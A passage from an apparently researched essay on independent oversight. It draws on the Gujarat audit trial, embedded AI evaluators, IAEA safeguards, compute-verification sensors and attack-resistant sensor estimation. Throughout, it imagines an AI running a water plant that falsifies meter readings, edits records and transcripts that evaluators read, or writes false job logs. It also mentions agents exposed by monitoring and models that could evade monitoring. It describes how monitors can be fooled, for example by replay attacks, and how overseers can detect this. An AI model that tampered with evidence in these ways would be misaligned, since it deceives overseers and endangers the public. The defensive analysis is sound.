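Some of the original gap may not be the auditors' fault. Plants knew the dates of the audits but not of the back-checks, so a plant could have run its filters for the auditor and turned them off afterwards, much as the Volkswagens did. An honest auditor would have reported a low reading that was accurate that day. This can't explain most of the gap, though, because plants under the new system also knew their audit dates.

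The same audit firms reported differently under the new system, so its results did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. A smaller comparison that also accounted for the plants' true pollution found a difference in the same direction, but it was not conclusive (p = 0.12).

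### Did the plants become cleaner?

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at 408 plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30.

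The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. These plants were the most likely to be punished if an auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

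The fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11, which is barely significant. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, citing the same plants' records of violations.

### Which change did the work?

The trial can't show which parts of the new system made auditors more accurate, because every plant under it got the whole package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, give some clues. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Under the old system, auditors who had recently had a client back-checked also became more accurate.

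Each part probably also depends on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors could win business by being known as lenient, which would work against the back-checks. Without a fixed fee, a randomly assigned auditor could be paid too little to do the measurements.

The same economists later reported on a parallel experiment in which the regulator inspected some plants twice as often. Compliance rose only slightly. They suspected poor targeting, since the extra inspections went to randomly chosen plants and found fewer extreme polluters than inspections of plants that officials chose. Random checks are a good way to test an auditor's honesty, but an overseer who wants to find the worst offenders should also follow up suspicions.

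The audit trial lasted only two years. Over a longer period, plants or auditors might have learned to bribe the back-checkers.

### What AI companies give their evaluators

AI evaluators work under different terms from Gujarat's auditors. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free access to models and computing credits. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, take no money from OpenAI for their project there, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

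Refusing a fee removes one conflict of interest, but the evaluator still depends on the company it evaluates. In Gujarat, the reward for a lenient auditor was next year's contract. The prospect of next year's access could make an unpaid evaluator lenient too, because it has little to study without access. METR's experience is some evidence against this worry. It published an unflattering account of OpenAI's agents in August 2026, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with it in November.

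The company may also control what the evaluator publishes. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Both sides understood informally that this review was only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

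In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. One asks for time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives its users, who would want to know before the fix.

### Evaluators inside the building

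In autumn 2026 both companies began letting evaluators work on their premises. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require redactions.

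It used that right extensively three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore had to take the conclusions largely on trust. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on agents used inside four companies, had few important redactions. The later report's subject was more commercially sensitive, which may explain the difference.

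METR's access still produced information that outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

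This figure resembles a Gujarat reading just under the limit, but that is weak evidence of anything improper. The evidence in Gujarat came from separate measurements and from readings across many plants that bunched just under the limit. Here there is only one figure, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR also used Anthropic's own data in its calculation, so it could check whether the public wording was fair but not, as a back-check would, whether the data were right.

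OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their developers' control. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

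The rights to publish differ from one arrangement to the next:

| Evaluator | May publish | Company may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Anything based only on public information; the rest after approval | Conclusions that depend on non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, November | Its conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence | Any non-public information |
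| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports, including which questions it could not assess | Confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Findings on released models, and which requests for access OpenAI refused | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |

Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers will see the results on internal models. The public won't see those results, even though a company may use its most capable models internally first.

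### Are these terms good enough?

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's are not. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees, she says, help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

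Anthropic's arrangement has critics too. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its authority at will. Both objections apply to almost any voluntary arrangement. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These ties are a reason to have more than one evaluator check important findings, since friendship can influence a judgement even when no money changes hands.

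The main reply to such criticism is that companies give this access voluntarily and might stop if evaluators insisted on publishing everything. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI fell short of Altman's promise but still welcomes the programme, because nobody forced the company to do anything. METR defended its informal terms of June partly by arguing that companies should be able to share technical details without those details spreading further.

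That is a good reason to accept imperfect terms for now, but not to consider them sufficient. Gujarat's plants could not bargain like this, because the law allowed the regulator to close a plant that submitted no audit. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the trial submitted none in a given year, and under the old system the dirtiest plants seem to have been the most likely not to submit one. So a law that required AI companies to admit evaluators would also need someone willing to enforce it.

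### The four changes applied to AI

Under random assignment, a public body rather than the developer would pick the evaluator from a list. The list would be short at first, and an evaluator needs months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, for example when financial auditors must learn a client's books. A three-year term that the company can't end early would keep most of the benefit of random assignment.

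The central pool could be a fund that developers pay into through a levy and that pays evaluators a fixed rate. The rate would have to cover the cost of actually doing the work, including having AI models read transcripts. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents depended on access that OpenAI donated. With money from such a fund, METR could have bought that access or used another company's model.

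Back-checks should be easier for AI evaluations than they were in Gujarat, because a plant's pollution changes from week to week and a saved copy of a model doesn't. Suppose an evaluator reports 50 findings and a second team, without warning, repeats the tests behind ten of them, chosen at random. The second team would have a 92% chance of rechecking at least one softened finding if the evaluator had softened ten of the 50, and about an even chance if it had softened three. The second team needs its own access to the model, so the company would have to agree in advance to an unannounced visit.

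Paying for accuracy is the riskiest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. It rewards an evaluator for agreeing with the back-check, so it rewards accuracy only when the back-check is right. In Gujarat, engineering colleges did the back-checks by taking fresh samples from the plant. But if two AI evaluators use the same AI judge to read the same transcripts, they could share its errors and both earn the bonus.

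### Independent of the company or of the AI?

All four changes protect the evaluator from pressure by the company that owns the AI system, but they don't stop the system from altering what the evaluator reads. The auditors in Gujarat did not face this second problem, because wastewater can't alter a recorded laboratory result.

An evaluator can be independent of the people who run an AI system without being independent of the AI, and vice versa. Suppose the town with the AI-run water plant hires an outside auditor and pays the auditor from a county fund. If the auditor only downloads chlorine readings from a database that the AI can edit, the auditor is independent of the plant's managers but not of the AI. The OpenAI monitoring tool that exposed the company's agents in July was independent of the agents but not of the company. METR's investigators came from outside the company but had to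 rely partly on transcripts that the agents could alter.

Embedded access can make an evaluator's evidence more or less reliable. METR expects to need deep access to internal systems to find out whether future models have stopped misbehaving or have only learned to evade the company's monitoring. At OpenAI, METR will be able to run saved versions of a model on its own, which gives it new evidence. But it will also read records from training and from OpenAI's monitoring, and embedded evaluators often work on machines that the company supplies. If the company's AI agents can write to those records or machines, a good contract with the company won't make the evidence reliable. Nuclear inspectors also work inside facilities run by others, but they bring their own instruments.

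The evaluator therefore needs to ask which AI systems could have changed each record, and when. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined. A list of the records the tested models could write to would be just as useful to readers and would probably reveal few trade secrets.

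## Nuclear inspectors' instruments inside someone else's plant

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert plutonium or uranium from peaceful uses to weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons accept these checks, called safeguards, when they join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The plants belong to the country or its companies, whose staff handle the material and keep the records. The IAEA's inspectors therefore face much the same problem as a health officer checking a water plant run by an AI.

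The Agency's glossary, IAEA (2022), sets the "significant quantity" of plutonium at just 8 kilograms, roughly the amount from which someone might make a nuclear explosive.

### Seals, cameras, samples and surprise visits

A seal shows whether someone has opened an enclosure, but it does not keep anyone out. The simplest kind closes a loop of wire around, say, the lid of a container. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* explains that each metal seal has unique markings on the inside, which the Agency records before use and examines again when the seal comes back. The Agency uses about 20,000 of these seals a year, each only once. Electronic seals monitor a loop of optical fibre and log every opening.

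Inspectors also have to examine the container, because a thief could cut through the back and leave the seal intact. A broken seal does not prove theft, since staff may have broken it in an emergency. The Agency measures the contents again to determine whether anything was taken.

According to the IAEA, more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors keep recording between visits. Each newer camera has a housing that shows any attempt to open it, and batteries in case someone cuts the power. Safeguards devices also sign their data. A camera uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each image, and attaches the code to the image. Anyone who alters the image can't calculate a matching code without the key. The signature shows that the image came from that camera and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the scene in front of the camera was genuine.

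Inspectors send samples of nuclear material to the Agency's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, or to approved laboratories in member countries. They also wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths, because microscopic particles can reveal undeclared past work. Before entering, they wipe their own hands and clothes so that they can tell whether they brought a particle in themselves. In hot cells, which are shielded rooms for highly radioactive material, the operator's staff have to take the sample while an inspector directs them.

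The Agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice before inspecting a plant that handles plutonium, but it may make some routine visits unannounced. At plants that make nuclear fuel, operators submit records of their work almost as it happens, and inspectors arrive at short notice on randomly chosen days. The operator therefore commits to a figure before it knows whether anyone will check it. Inspectors can also visit two plants at the same time, so that one plant can't lend material to the other and have it counted twice.

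### Sharing an instrument with the operator

Modern plants are highly automated, and some measurements need expensive sensors deep inside the process. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) explains why the Agency sometimes shares such sensors with the operator. Sharing saves money, reduces inspectors' radiation exposure, and can provide data the Agency could not get with its own equipment. But an operator who knows exactly how an instrument performs, and sees its data, can more easily make it give false readings.

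The Agency therefore takes precautions at each stage:

1. **Before approval,** experts look for ways to defeat the design. They assume that the operator has a government's help, owns a copy of the instrument to practise on, and knows everything about it except the passwords and secret keys.
2. **During installation,** technicians enclose the sensors and every cable that carries unsigned data in casings that show tampering. Inspectors later examine these surfaces, partly at random.
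3. **In use,** the equipment signs the data as close to the sensor as possible. After that, the data can travel through ordinary cables. At one site, they cross the host country's network and sit on its computers.
4. **During maintenance,** the operator may not open the equipment unless an inspector is present, and the Agency approves every software update.
5. **When reporting,** the operator declares its own figure before it sees the shared data.

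The last rule matters because every measurement has some error. Suppose a container holds 10.0 kg of plutonium and the shared instrument reads 9.8 kg. An operator who saw this reading first could declare 9.8 kg and remove the other 0.2 kg before anyone measured the container again.

Adding these protections late is expensive. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) describes a plant whose builders ran long sensor cables without protective conduit, so workers later had to add several hundred metres of it. Digitising the data closer to the sensors would have avoided much of this work.

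Operators sometimes ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the Agency's equipment. Without these protections, Tolk and Zendel write, "the only valid answer is 'I don't know'". Even with them, an operator could put shielding or a radiation source near a detector, which would then accurately measure conditions the operator had altered. An AI could similarly make a chlorine analyser's readings misleading by injecting chlorine just upstream of the sample tap.

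The town could apply most of these rules to that analyser. The health officer would seal the analyser and its sample line, and a module inside the seal would sign each reading. But the rule about declaring first would not work, because the AI needs the readings immediately to set the chlorine dose. Tolk and colleagues advise against sharing when a delay in getting readings would cause the operator serious problems. So the officer would need a second analyser whose readings the AI does not receive until it has submitted its report.

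### Accounting for plutonium

The Agency's main tool is bookkeeping. At regular intervals a plant counts its stock and calculates the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a small plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. It starts the year with 155 kg, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and ends with 160 kg:

155 + 300 − 290 − 160 = 5 kg

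This figure should be zero in a store of sealed, countable items. It rarely is in a plant that handles liquids and powders, because every measurement is slightly off and some material sticks to the equipment. Whether measurement error could explain 5 kg depends on the uncertainties of the four terms, which combine as in the uncertainty budget for a shop scale. For plants that separate plutonium, the IAEA expects a total standard uncertainty of about 1%, which is 3 kg if it applies to the 300 kg received. A common rule is to raise an alarm at twice the standard uncertainty, or 6 kg, so 5 kg would not trigger one.

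The same rule gives very different protection in a large plant:

| | Small plant | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium received in a year | 300 kg | 8,000 kg |
| Standard uncertainty (1%) | 3 kg | 80 kg |
| Alarm level | 6 kg | 160 kg |
| Chance of an alarm if nothing is missing | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Chance of an alarm if 8 kg is missing | 75% | 2.9% |

Stealing a significant quantity from the large plant hardly changes the chance of an alarm. The operator would not even have to falsify the books, because the loss would fall within the measurement uncertainty.

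At Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant, the accounts alone were not enough to distinguish a theft from a constant measurement error. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plant could not account for 206 kg of plutonium, about 3% of the nearly seven tonnes it had separated since 1977. In April it reduced the figure to 59 kg, partly by recalculating how much had gone into waste. No evidence of theft emerged. But 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, and a constant measurement error of 1% over all those years would have amounted to about 69 kg.

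Closing the books more often helps against a sudden theft. If the large plant did so every month with the same 1% uncertainty, the chance that a loss of 8 kg in one month would trigger an alarm would rise to about 21%. That is still low, and a thief could take less than a kilogram a month instead. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras, which can show that someone moved material even when the accounts are too imprecise to show a loss.

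### Remeasuring what the operator declared

The calculation also assumes that the operator's figures are honest. Suppose the 160 kg of closing stock at the small plant is in 200 cans, each with a declared 0.8 kg. Someone who wanted 8 kg could empty ten cans and leave the books unchanged. The inspectors choose 40 cans at random and measure them. The chance that all ten empty cans escape is:

(160/200) × (159/199) × … × (151/191) ≈ 0.10

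The inspectors therefore have a chance of about 0.90 of finding at least one.

To plan an inspection, the Agency works backwards from the chance of failure it will accept. If inspectors check n of N cans, each falsified can escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N, and all D falsified cans escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to the accepted chance of failure, β, gives:

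n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

With N = 200, D = 10 and β = 0.1, the formula gives 42 cans, which is slightly more than necessary because the formula is approximate.

The result also assumes that inspectors detect a falsified can whenever they measure one. If their instrument detected one only half the time, the chance of catching the thief would fall to about 66%. And instead of emptying ten cans, a thief could take 5% from every can. Every can in the sample would then be short, but a quick measurement might miss so small a difference. The Agency therefore uses quick methods on many items in its sample and precise ones on a few.

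Inspectors also use the sample to estimate the total error in the declared stock. Suppose the declared weights of the 40 cans are on average 0.03 kg higher than the inspectors' results, and that the individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 kg. Over 200 cans, the overstatement is:

200 × 0.03 = 6 kg, with a standard uncertainty of 200 × 0.05/√40 ≈ 1.6 kg

The true closing stock is then about 154 kg instead of 160, and the material unaccounted for is 11 kg instead of 5. That is more than a significant quantity and more than random error is likely to explain. A fault in the inspectors' instrument could still explain it, so that instrument has to be sound, just as the back-checks in Gujarat had to be.

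### When one false statement is enough

The sampling formula applies equally to facts that an AI reports. Suppose the AI at the water plant ends each month with a list of 200 completed jobs, such as replacing a filter or closing a valve. The health officer wants a 90% chance of finding at least one false entry:

| False entries among the 200 | Entries to check |
|---|---|
| 20 | 22 |
| 10 | 42 |
| 5 | 74 |
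| 2 | 137 |
| 1 | 180 |

Random checks work well against plutonium theft partly because a thief needs 8 kg and so must falsify many items or a few large ones. An AI may be able to hide a contaminated well with only one false entry. The officer should therefore check every entry that could by itself hide something serious, and sample only the rest. False entries may also be harder to recognise than empty cans. An engineer can see whether a filter is new, but may not be able to tell whether a faulty sensor caused an alarm.

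Material accounting carries over more directly. Suppose the plant treats 2,000 cubic metres of water a day and the AI reports adding 1.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre. That is 3 kg a day, or 90 kg in 30 days. The officer weighs the chlorine store at the start of the month (210 kg) and at the end (300 kg), and the supplier confirms directly to the officer that it delivered 150 kg. Only 60 kg has left the store:

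210 + 150 − 300 = 60 kg

Ordinary scales are accurate enough to show that the AI's figure is far too high, and this check needs no access to the plant's software. However, it covers only the monthly total, so the AI could use exactly 90 kg in a month and still leave the water untreated for a night.

### Inspectors' sensors in AI data centres

Several recent proposals would apply such methods to AI, to check compliance with agreements between countries, such as a limit on training very large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six separate ways to do this. One relies on security features inside the AI chips, and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). The other two use devices outside the chips. One uses network taps, which copy some of the data that chips exchange, and the other uses physical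 sensors such as power meters.

Baker and colleagues see good reason to measure a chip from outside, because a chip that reports on itself is both the instrument and the thing measured. Researchers with small budgets have also repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Inspectors could design outside devices purely for security and add them to existing data centres.

Two papers develop parts of this idea in more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a recorder for all data that enter or leave a data centre. The recorder would store the time and a "hash", a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses simulation to examine what a single meter for a whole site could reveal.

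| Device | What it would measure | How ready it is | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sensor on each chip | How much energy the chip uses, and whether the pattern fits the declared work | Tested on single chips | The energy per calculation varies; full coverage could need millions of sensors |
| One power meter per site | Patterns in total demand | Simulated | The simulation assumes that power supplies and storage do not smooth out the pattern |
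| Network tap | A random sample of the data exchanged between servers or chips | Analysis methods and suitable taps still need work | Inspectors need unencrypted data or the keys; full coverage requires redesigned hardware |
| Recorder at the site's boundary | Hashes and times of all traffic in and out | Proposed | It cannot tell whether the rules allow the declared work |

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the first of these. He placed a coil around the power supply cable of one Nvidia chip and taught a program to recognise the declared work (running a small AI model and sitting idle) and raise an alarm at anything else. The program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm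 figure is less impressive than it looks.

The monitor's weak point is the reference recording, which inspectors have to make on the operator's chip. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor will treat training as normal. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level. The monitor then missed every part of the best-hidden training run and gave no sign that it had failed. A test with undisguised training would not have exposed the fault, because the monitor still detected almost all of it. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and then test the monitor with training that is as hard to detect as the kind they fear. This is the same commutability problem that arises with processed blood serum.

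### How much computing a power meter can miss

Inspectors could also use a power meter for a form of accounting that tracks energy instead of plutonium, checking whether the declared calculations explain all the energy used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a check could miss. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, the same type of calculation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. An inspector who knows only how many calculations the operator declared has to accept any total that averages out within that range. If the declared work used energy near the low end, the operator could use the difference for hidden work.

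In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared number format over the same period. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip handles simpler formats faster. This upper limit is cautious because it assumes the worst value of every unknown, but Kimpson and colleagues also found a specific way to hide work equal to 0.41 times that capacity. If inspectors could impose several further restrictions and rerun the declared work themselves, the limit would fall to 0.059.

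Even in that best case, a small percentage of a large total can still be a large amount, as at the large plutonium plant. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, 5.9% is the full output of 590 chips. Whether that output matters depends on how much computing a forbidden model needs, and Baker and colleagues note that this requirement falls as methods improve. They consider outside sensors most suitable for the early years of an agreement, when a small undeclared share would do less harm.

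Undeclared data centres are a separate problem. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide. Power demand alone does not show which of them run AI, and inspectors would also need electricity companies to cooperate.

The operators object that an inspector's device could spy on them or sabotage their chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that all sides use the same simple, published design and take apart randomly chosen devices to check them. They still expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined country could get around the technical methods. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

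### Letting readings out and no commands in

A one-way data link, also called a data diode, can reduce both sides' fears. In its simplest form, it is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other. Readings can leave the instrument, but no command can come back, whatever software runs at the far end. Kimpson's coil has a similar advantage, because it senses the current without a data connection to the chip.

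Baker and colleagues suggest disconnecting inspectors' devices from the internet in many cases. This would reassure an operator that the devices can't easily send out secrets and that inspectors can't send a harmful command to thousands of devices at once. A one-way link that only carries data out would block such commands but could still leak secrets, so the operator would still want to limit what the device may send.

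One-way links could also restrict the AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) considers a rule under which chips holding a model's early layers may send data to chips holding the later layers but not receive data from them. Training has to send corrections backwards through the layers, so the rule would obstruct training. Operators would probably need specially built network equipment, and it is unclear whether they could get around the rule.

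The main drawback of a one-way link is that it makes maintenance harder. The receiver cannot request a lost reading, so the instrument has to number its readings and send each one several times. Nobody can recalibrate or update the instrument remotely either. Tolk and colleagues recommend remote maintenance because it saves visits to nuclear plants, but it requires a link that carries commands inwards. A town with one chlorine analyser can easily send a technician, but an agency with thousands of instruments might prefer a well-protected two-way link.

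At the water plant, a one-way link would carry readings from the officer's sealed analyser to a server outside. An AI that broke into the server could not change the analyser's settings, but it could edit or delete the stored readings. The officer would therefore also want each reading signed and numbered, so that signatures would reveal edits and gaps in the numbering would reveal deletions.

### Which statements a sensor can check

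Outside sensors are good at measuring how much of something there is, whether it is present, and when something happened. Many of an AI's statements include a claim of this kind, but it is often not the most important part:

| The AI's statement | What an independent channel could confirm | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| "I tested the new code for 40 minutes last night" | The chips were busy for those 40 minutes | Whether the tests can find faults |
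| "I warned every affected household" | 1,200 messages left the server at 7:10 | Whether the warning was correct |
| "The low reading was a sensor fault" | A second sensor read 0.5 mg/L at the same time | What was wrong with the first sensor |

Confirming the timing or quantity can still be useful. For example, when METR compared the transcripts of OpenAI's agents with their message archive, a network tap outside the agents' reach could have shown how many messages the board had actually received.

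Baker and colleagues also propose rerunning random parts of the declared computing on chips that the inspectors trust. Unlike a power meter, this can show that a particular model produced a particular answer from a particular input. But if the AI at the water plant wrongly blamed a low reading on a faulty sensor, a perfect rerun would produce the same wrong explanation.

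## Experiments and theorems on sensors that can be fooled

Nuclear inspectors use seals and signed data to keep some instruments out of the operator's reach, but an overseer may not have any instrument that is certainly out of reach. For example, the AI at the water plant might be able to change some of the chlorine meters, and the health officer might not know which. Control engineers and AI researchers have worked out what an overseer can still learn in this position.

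### Five meters, some of them corrupted

Suppose five meters measure the same water, which really contains 0.15 mg/L of chlorine, and the AI makes some of them show 0.60.

| Corrupted meters | Readings (mg/L) | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14, 0.14, 0.15, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Two | 0.14, 0.15, 0.16, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Three | 0.14, 0.16, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

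The median is the middle reading. Two corrupted meters can't push it outside the range of the three uncorrupted ones, because at most two of the five readings can lie outside that range. The AI can only move the median within the range, here from 0.15 to 0.16.

With three corrupted meters the median fails, and so would any other method. If the AI may have changed up to three meters, the last row could come from water with 0.15 mg/L and three corrupted meters, or from water with 0.60 mg/L and two. In general, if an attacker can corrupt up to q of p sensors, the overseer can be sure of recovering the true value only if

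p ≥ 2q + 1

Detecting that something is wrong takes fewer meters, only q + 1, because a single uncorrupted meter will disagree with the corrupted ones. An officer who worries only about falsely high readings could act on the lowest of the five, which is still 0.14 in the last row. But one meter with an ordinary fault could then set off an alarm, and an AI could cause false alarms on purpose until people stopped responding to them.

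### Sensors in different places

In a real plant, conditions change and the sensors rarely all measure the same thing. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extend the bound to this case. They describe the plant by a state x, a list of quantities such as the chlorine levels in the tank and in the water main:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

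y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and C describes how the sensors respond to the state. The readings are y, and e is whatever the attacker adds to them. For a sound sensor e is zero, and for a corrupted one it can take any value.

Suppose a low and a high chlorine level would give different readings on only four sensors, and the attacker can corrupt two. If the level is low, the attacker makes two of the four show "high". If it is high, the attacker makes the other two show "low". The officer sees the same four readings either way. To prevent this, any two possible states must, over time, give different readings on more than 2q sensors, where q is the number the attacker can corrupt. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives the same condition in another form. The state must stay observable after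 any 2q sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining readings still determine it. This condition is exact only for sensors without random error.

Because the state changes in a known way, sensors in different places can check each other. Say the plant has three chlorine meters in the tank and two in the main. Water takes an hour to reach the main and loses 10% of its chlorine on the way. The tank holds 0.50 mg/L, but the AI makes two of the tank meters show 0.70, so the median of the three is 0.70. An hour later, both meters in the main show 0.45, which implies that the tank held 0.45/0.9 = 0.50. The median of all five values is 0.50, the correct level.

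This only works if the officer knows how much chlorine the water loses on the way. If the AI supplies that figure, it can report 36% instead of 10%. The officer would then calculate 0.70 from the meters in the main too, although nobody has tampered with them.

*Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) points out that nobody can reconstruct a system's state once an attacker has corrupted half or more of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all systems can tolerate any number below half. But "almost all" is a mathematical term here, and the exceptions can include real plants in which a meter on one pipe doesn't respond at all to what happens in another.

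### Why meters on one network count as one

The bound depends on how many sensors the attacker can corrupt, and Fawzi and colleagues count an attack on a sensor's communication link as an attack on the sensor. If all five of the town's meters report through one control system, an AI that gains write access to that system can corrupt all five at once, so they give no more protection than one meter would. The same is true of five meters that share a password or get their software updates from the same source.

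The officer should therefore count the separate things an AI would have to break into. If each meter signs its readings with its own key, an AI that breaks into the shared network can block the readings but can't alter them unnoticed, so the five meters again count as five.

### Old readings and a secret disturbance

An attacker who controls every sensor can hide an attack by replaying earlier, genuine readings. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, was built to damage the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how it took over the industrial controllers and sat between the sensors and the plant's own control program. One controller could handle the valves and pressure sensors of up to 984 centrifuges, so taking over that controller was enough to falsify all their readings. Until the attack began, the malware passed signals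 through unchanged. It then recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop to the control room during the attack. It is unclear how much damage Stuxnet did.

A replay is easy to carry out because the attacker needs no detailed knowledge of the plant, as *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) notes. It is also hard to spot when a plant runs steadily, because old readings then have the same average and spread as new ones and a statistical check finds nothing unusual. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) study a defence in which the operator adds a small random disturbance to the process and checks that the readings respond to it.

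At the water plant, a computer that only the officer controls could raise or lower the chlorine dose slightly each hour, at random, so that the level ends up 0.02 mg/L above or below normal. Suppose the meter's random error has a standard deviation of 0.02 mg/L. After 24 hours, the officer compares the average reading in the 12 "high" hours with the average in the 12 "low" hours:

| | Expected difference (mg/L) | Standard error (mg/L) |
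|---|---|---|
| Live readings | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| Yesterday's readings, replayed | 0 | 0.012 |

The replayed readings follow yesterday's random choices, which are independent of today's. If the officer raises an alarm whenever the difference is below 0.02, a replay goes undetected about 4% of the time, and live readings set off a false alarm on fewer than 1% of days.

The disturbance makes the plant run less steadily, so Liu and colleagues look for a disturbance that makes replays easiest to detect for a given loss of performance. Halving the size of the disturbance would roughly quadruple the hours needed to reach the same confidence.

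The disturbance also has to stay secret, because an AI that knew the officer's random choices could calculate readings to match. Neither this test nor spiking the water would catch an AI that added a constant to every live reading. In software, an overseer could supply a new random string and ask for a test log that contains it. The AI could then not pass off last week's log as today's, though it could still write a false log that included the string.

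### Rewards that the system observes only on the spot

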